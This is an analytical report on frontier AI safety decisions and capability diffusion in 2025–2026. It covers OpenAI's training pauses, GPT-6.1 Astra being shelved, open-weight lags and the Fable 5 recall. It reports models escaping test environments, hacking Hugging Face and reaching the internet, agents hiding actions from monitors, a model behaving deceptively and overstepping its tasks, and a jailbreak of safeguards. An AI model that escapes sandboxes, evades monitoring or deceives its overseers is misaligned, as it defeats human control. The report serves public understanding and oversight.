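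The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient evaluations, including automated tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental.

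Both cases are weaker evidence of commercial pressure than Anthropic's policy is. A company can test faster without testing worse, and neither company said competition was the reason. But a late model card does prevent outsiders from examining the safety evidence before people start using the model.

### The August 2026 training pause

The clearest examples of restraint come from OpenAI in the second half of 2026, and they followed an accident. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then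 checked each type of work individually before letting it resume.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automated system rewards it for doing well. Because the tasks can involve running code and using tools, a model can do damage at this stage, before any customer has access to it. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller runs continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

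The new precautions cost money as well as time. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Before the incident, it had monitored the work it considered riskiest but not every run with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure.

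Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. This is partly convincing, because the concern about Astra came from tests of what the model might do, and OpenAI acted on it before release. But OpenAI named the incident in its own post as one of two developments behind the slowdown, and some of the changes closed gaps that the company could have closed before July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began to revise the Preparedness Framework.

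### The September pause

The stricter rules didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

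In August, OpenAI set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to halt the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The alert on 20 September came well within the first 30-minute limit. If OpenAI classed it as one of the most serious, the shutdown took much longer than planned.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live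 internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and restricted internet access before restarting.

OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of harder routes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they had not verified this.

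### Withholding a finished model

A company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models. Its next model may arrive later, but its current customers may notice nothing. A company that withholds a nearly finished model has already paid for most of the training and gives up sales it could have made within weeks. Withholding a model is therefore a harder test of whether a company will accept a commercial loss. But it does not prevent accidents inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so no decision about their release could have prevented the attack.

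In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its assigned task without checking back. Jain said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but that a model that keeps going is also more likely to do something nobody authorised.

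The decision was not directly related to the escape eight days earlier, which involved a different model. It probably hurt OpenAI commercially less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier in September, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and planned further releases soon. OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell when it withheld the upgrade, whereas a company whose best model had fallen behind a rival's would have had much more to lose.

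Other developers also slowed some of their work in 2026. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### Whether caution came before harm

OpenAI's main decisions differ in what prompted them and in how much harm had already happened.

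| OpenAI's decision | What prompted it | Had harm already happened? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: stop risky research runs | Break-in at Hugging Face and other services | Yes | Work resumed in stages under new controls |
| August: pause training of models meant for release | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Yes from the break-in, but none known from Astra | Two weeks |
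| September: pause work on the most capable models | A model in training reached a public chatbot | An escape, but with little known damage | 11 days |
| September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | None known from this model | OpenAI cancelled the October release |

The shelved release was the only clear case of a company acting on test results before anything had gone wrong with the model. But by then OpenAI had spent two months under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and Sam Altman had just endorsed a call for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model it knew was more deceptive than the last one would have been embarrassing, and another accident could have been expensive. These pressures may have influenced the decision as much as concern for users did, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let us separate their effects.

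Caution also made commercial sense in both of OpenAI's cases, so they don't show that commercial incentives matter less than economists think. Hugging Face knew whose agents had attacked it, and could complain publicly and seek compensation. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product.

If commercial incentives determine how careful companies are, they should be least careful when the victims would be strangers and nobody could trace the harm to one company. One commitment in Anthropic's policy goes against this prediction. The company promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Most customers gain little from those safeguards, and some lose a little when they block legitimate work. But Anthropic dropped its promise to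 stop development, and stopping would probably cost the company much more than maintaining existing safeguards.

OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and then for 11 days while its rivals remained free to continue. A company can therefore pause briefly despite competition, at least if it is near the front. Anthropic, however, was worried about an open-ended pause that would last until safeguards caught up with capabilities, which no company is known to have tried.

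### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI chose when to announce the pauses, how to describe them and what to reveal about their cost. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. A company that cut a week of testing would have little reason to mention it, so public cases may understate how often companies give in to commercial pressure. Companies may also abandon dangerous models or postpone launches without telling anyone, in which case the public cases would understate their caution. Nobody knows which kind of hidden decision is more common.

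Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, offices and tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Employees are to share information with them except in a few categories, including model designs, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood also had limits, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Companies have a legitimate reason to protect their designs from competitors. But a model's design can determine whether anyone can monitor its reasoning, so evaluators who can't see the design may miss an important source of risk.

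A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge a company's motives from outside. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into whether they had leaked information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The three say they had warned colleagues about possible new designs that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

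## How a capability spreads after its first release

Even if a developer withholds a model, other people can get a similar ability by downloading a rival's weights, adapting them, training on a hosted model's answers, stealing weights, or working out for themselves how to train an equally good model. Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, illustrates most of these routes.

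### Downloading and copying weights

Moonshot released K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Anyone with a copy can pass it on without Moonshot knowing.

Running the model is much harder than storing it. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. For each token (a word or part of a word), K3 activates 16 of its 896 groups of parameters, called experts, so only 104 billion parameters are used. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts. A laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory could hold about 4 per cent of the file. The version of the page for Dell customers lists one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips.

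People without such a server can rent the model. On the day the weights came out, seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike DeepSeek's R1 the year before, was not priced as a discount substitute for American models. Running one standard set of tests on K3 cost $2,437.

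Moonshot's licence also limits who may host K3. A business that offers models as a service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve-month period. This may slow large cloud companies, but it does not hinder someone running the model privately.

The cost of hardware therefore doesn't keep K3 from ordinary users, but it pushes most of them towards hosting companies, which can monitor them.

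Downloads are only a rough measure of how widely open weights spread. Chinese models lead American ones in Hugging Face's download figures, but one automated system may download the same model every day, while a hosting company may download it once and serve millions of people. Traffic is better evidence of use. The Manhattan Institute cites a study in which Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026 models from Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45 per cent of its weekly volume. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, so these shares may not hold for the wider market.

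### Fine-tuned descendants

Someone who has downloaded a model can also fine-tune it, which takes examples of the behaviour they want and more computing power than running it. Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro gives an idea of the gain. It has the same number of parameters as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial certification exams. Outsiders know the model less well and mostly have less computing power, so they may improve its general ability less, but they can still make it much better at one narrow job.

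Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which are probably compressed copies or experiments that nobody uses. But some are substantial. The Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models.

Models derived from a released model can inherit its faults as well as its abilities. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by CrowdStrike, a security company, that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics such as Tibet. Even if DeepSeek fixed such a fault in the original, each derived model could keep it until its own maintainer fixed it.

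Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, but some open models rarely refuse anyway. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In separate tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but the British institute got past these refusals by asking again.

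Progress also brings abilities to cheaper hardware. Larger models generally scored better in *JFinBench*, but a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models that each had a trillion parameters, about twice as many as it had. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 36 billion parameters that beat GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, on two tests, though it trailed on factual accuracy and on reasoning about long texts. A model of that size would take up about 18 gigabytes if its weights were stored at four bits each, the format K3 uses, and would fit in the memory of a good laptop. High running costs delay private use of a new ability, but they may not prevent it for long.

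### Distillation from a hosted model

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy some of what the model has learned. In distillation, the copier sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The copier needs accounts, a reasonably capable model to start from, and computing power for training. A billion tokens of answers would cost only $15,000 at K3's price of $15 per million.

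The copier sees only the hosted model's outputs, so it doesn't get the weights or the design. It also learns little about subjects the model refuses to discuss.

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, considers legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but objects to large-scale covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

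The known cases rest largely on accusations by American companies and officials. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of widely distilling their models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. The advisory also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

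K3 is the most disputed case. Six days after its launch, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. He did not detail how the government knew, according to CyberScoop. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the leaderboard that K3 topped, told The Information that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models".

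Both sides could be partly right. Fable's answers could have improved K3 in the later stages of training, but they couldn't have supplied its architecture, which Moonshot credits with much of K3's roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over its predecessor, K2. Nobody has published a comparison of K3 trained with and without the disputed data, so outsiders can't tell how much Fable's answers contributed to its performance.

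A developer can slow distillation by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts. But according to ASIS International, a congressional investigation found that after American labs tightened access, Chinese users and firms got in through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. Moonshot's next models will be a partial test of this claim, if access does get harder.

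### Stolen and leaked weights

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights gets more than a distiller does, because the thief has the whole model, possibly before its release, and can run it without the developer's monitoring or filters. Theft requires a way into the developer's systems or help from an insider, and running the stolen model takes the same hardware as any other model of that size. An outside partner who legitimately holds a copy could leak it without breaking into anything.

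The size of the file gives developers some protection. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, it takes two weeks, which gives security staff much more time to notice the transfer.

At the end of 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed. The closest case was that of a former Google engineer indicted in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but trade secrets need not include a working model. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, since a government or company that had stolen them would have good reason to use them secretly. How far a stolen model spreads depends on what the thief does with it. If the thief posts the weights online, the model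 is in the same position as K3.

### Rediscovery at falling cost

Capabilities would spread even if nobody copied anything, because they become cheaper to reproduce. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Costs fall partly because chips deliver more computing per dollar and partly because better algorithms need less computing for the same result.

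Suppose a capability costs *C* to train today, a newcomer has a budget of *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. The newcomer can afford it once this equals *B*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

The table applies the formula to a capability that costs $100 million today.

| Fall in cost each year | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $10 million |
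|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| By a factor of 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |

These waits depend heavily on *g*, which nobody knows precisely. The fall from $1,000 to $5 in four years is a factor of about 3.8 a year. Pilz and colleagues also report that hardware doubled in value for money about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these give a factor of about 3.6 a year. For language models, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later at a tenth of the price, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year. The figures agree well, but two of them concern image recognition, the third is Mosaic's claim about its own work, and all are several years old.

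The computing needed to reach a given capability may be falling faster for newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch's general index of capability (148 against 150). At that rate, the computing needed would fall more than a hundredfold in a year, which is hard to believe as a general trend. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure as speculative, OpenAI may have used more computing than it needed, and Moonshot may have learned from other developers' research or models.

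The formula also leaves out the skilled staff and suitable data a newcomer needs, since *C* covers only computing for training. But the newcomer can avoid some of the leader's failed experiments, because it already knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how to get there. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure along with K3's weights, which should help others build something similar. The newcomer's budget may also grow. If it doubles every year while the cost falls threefold a year, the wait drops from 4.2 years to 2.6.

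Pilz and colleagues call this widening of access the access effect. The same efficiency gains also have a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model than before. In the example, once $1 million is enough for the original capability, $100 million buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. The leaders therefore stay ahead even as others reach the capabilities the leaders used to have. They can extend the lead by raising their spending faster or keeping discoveries secret. Their lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since.

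The spread of a capability remains dangerous even if the leading developers keep their lead permanently. If helping someone make a biological weapon takes a certain level of ability, any model that reaches that level is dangerous, even if the leading model is much better. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing the few developers with the largest computing budgets, but only for a time. Limiting access to chips could extend that time by raising costs for newcomers.

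### How long the lag is

Measured lags are much shorter than the waits in the table because the developers of the best open models spend far more than $1 million and can learn from the leaders in several ways. Rediscovery alone is unlikely to explain such short lags. With costs falling threefold to sixfold a year, a developer four months behind would need 55 to 69 per cent of the leader's budget. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot used far less computing than that for K2.5.

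In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models lag the best models of any kind by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its general index, which combines many benchmarks (standardised tests), and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method favours open models, because it counts them as having caught up if they win in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

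In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattack capability. The estimate is based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute ran each model on the simulation ten times and compared how far the models got on average.

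Other measures give broadly similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for cyber skills from October 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
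| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.2 appears to be 3.4 to nearly 7 months behind, depending on the test. UK AISI treats the result from the simulated attack as weaker evidence, because it has fewer tests of that kind.

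It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on its cyber tests for most of 2025, and open models have since gained ground. On Epoch's general measure, the lag has grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag has also varied widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1 arrived only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, though R1 didn't fully catch up.

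### Why benchmarks can mislead

Epoch warns that its figure may understate the true lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a poor set-up there can make an open model look worse than it is. Leading closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which a comparison of public models misses.

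A model can also be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beats Claude Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of long programming tasks, though Moonshot acknowledges that Fable's score may have suffered because it switched to a fallback on 35 per cent of the tasks. The British and American institutes found that K3 was far behind the frontier in cyberattacks.

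| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 per cent comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. That is plausible, since a hosted model that refuses to write exploits gives anyone distilling it few examples to train on. But Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on such tasks. K3 never achieved the most serious result in the browser test, which was running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models did so for about half of the 41 flaws.

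For an attacker, though, the gap may be smaller than the measured one. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but in the public versions those safeguards may block an attacker's requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and in one of its ten runs it completed all 32 steps. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected networks more than to well-guarded ones.

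UK AISI estimates that one full-length run at the network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. More attempts can partly make up for a less capable model, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

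The consequences of a lag of a few months also depend on how capable the models are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but a model several months behind the best is now good enough for a lot of paid work. UK AISI regards the months before open models catch up as a short window in which defenders can prepare.

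## Holding back or recalling a model the developer still hosts

During those months, models with the newest abilities run only on a few companies' servers. The companies can still hold a model back, change it or switch it off, and a government can order them to. All of this happened in the United States in 2025 and 2026, and the downsides varied widely.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said, and over the weekend people posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day and didn't require users to install anything.

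OpenAI later explained that it had started using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as a training signal, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. As Collingridge would have expected, the fault became obvious only in wide use. But OpenAI ran every copy, so it could correct the fault within days. It also had a good substitute in the old version, which everyone had been using the week before.

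### Mythos Preview and the June executive order

A new model is harder to withdraw than an update, because people start using it for things the old one couldn't do. A developer can reduce this problem by giving only a few users access at first. In early April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find flaws in important software before attackers did.

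According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks that Anthropic had described. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. These figures include issues that had not been fixed, so they overstate how much safer the software had become. But defenders got a head start that an immediate public release would not have given them.

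The federal government also took notice of the launch. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The public launch may come later still.

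Trump put off signing an earlier draft, which had a 90-day window, after the industry objected, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts. The final order explicitly rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

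Anthropic launched two versions of its next model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners, while the general public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

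The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still get nothing harmful. The American government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses before the launch. The Information reported that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans.

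At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its central demand, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg found that the letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

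A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The ban therefore covered a user in Toronto, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers. An email address and a payment card don't reveal someone's nationality, and many requests come from other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know who typed them. The company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

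### How dangerous the flaw was

The government acted on a report that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and put its product ahead of safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's.

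Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. It said the method consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's tests were sound, what Amazon demonstrated therefore added almost no risk.

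That doesn't fully answer the government's worry. Underneath its safeguards, Fable was the model that Anthropic itself called better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. A trick that exposed routine abilities in one test might have exposed rarer ones in another, and Anthropic concedes that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. But recalling models because of this possibility would mean recalling every capable hosted model, since none is immune to jailbreaks.

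Officials offered little to support the wider fear. Lutnick's letter contained no technical explanation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but he did not describe what it had found. He said such assessments are the job of another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position, but most of it comes from Anthropic.

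### The return of both models

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than the other model. This was presumably because Anthropic and the government knew who its users were. In another letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). He exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

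Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, which promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often, and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the requests it blocks.

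The recall therefore changed how the model behaves for every user. No government could have done this with Kimi K2.7, because Moonshot doesn't control the copies. It is less clear whether the change made anyone safer, since weaker models could do the same things. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic has kept the two tiers since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

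### GPT-5.6 and customers chosen with the government

While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

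The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. The Decoder, drawing on The Information, reports that after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. The review was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just watched Commerce shut down a rival's model, so refusing would have been very risky.

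TechCentral quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also argued that such a process keeps good tools from partners abroad and the people who defend computer networks. A government that knows of a particular threat may be better placed than a company to decide which hospitals or power companies need a model first. But it could also use that choice to reward friends, and outsiders couldn't check, because OpenAI didn't publish the customers' names.

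The three cases differ in who made the decision and how many people it affected.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | Commerce Department, by order | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Timing | Before any public release | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Glasswing partners | Nobody | Customers the government approved |
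| Time until public access | Under three months, in the form of Fable 5 | 19 days | 13 days |

Limits on release do not stop a company from using a model internally or training its successor. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi therefore argues that the policy slows deployment but not development. He thinks the first few weeks of delay do little harm, since companies need that time for other preparations, but that delays of several months would let foreign rivals close much of the gap. Longer delays would also leave outsiders knowing less about what the leading companies have.

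### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The June directive treated letting a foreigner use a model over the internet as exporting the model. Commerce had never done this, and lawyers doubt that the law allows it.

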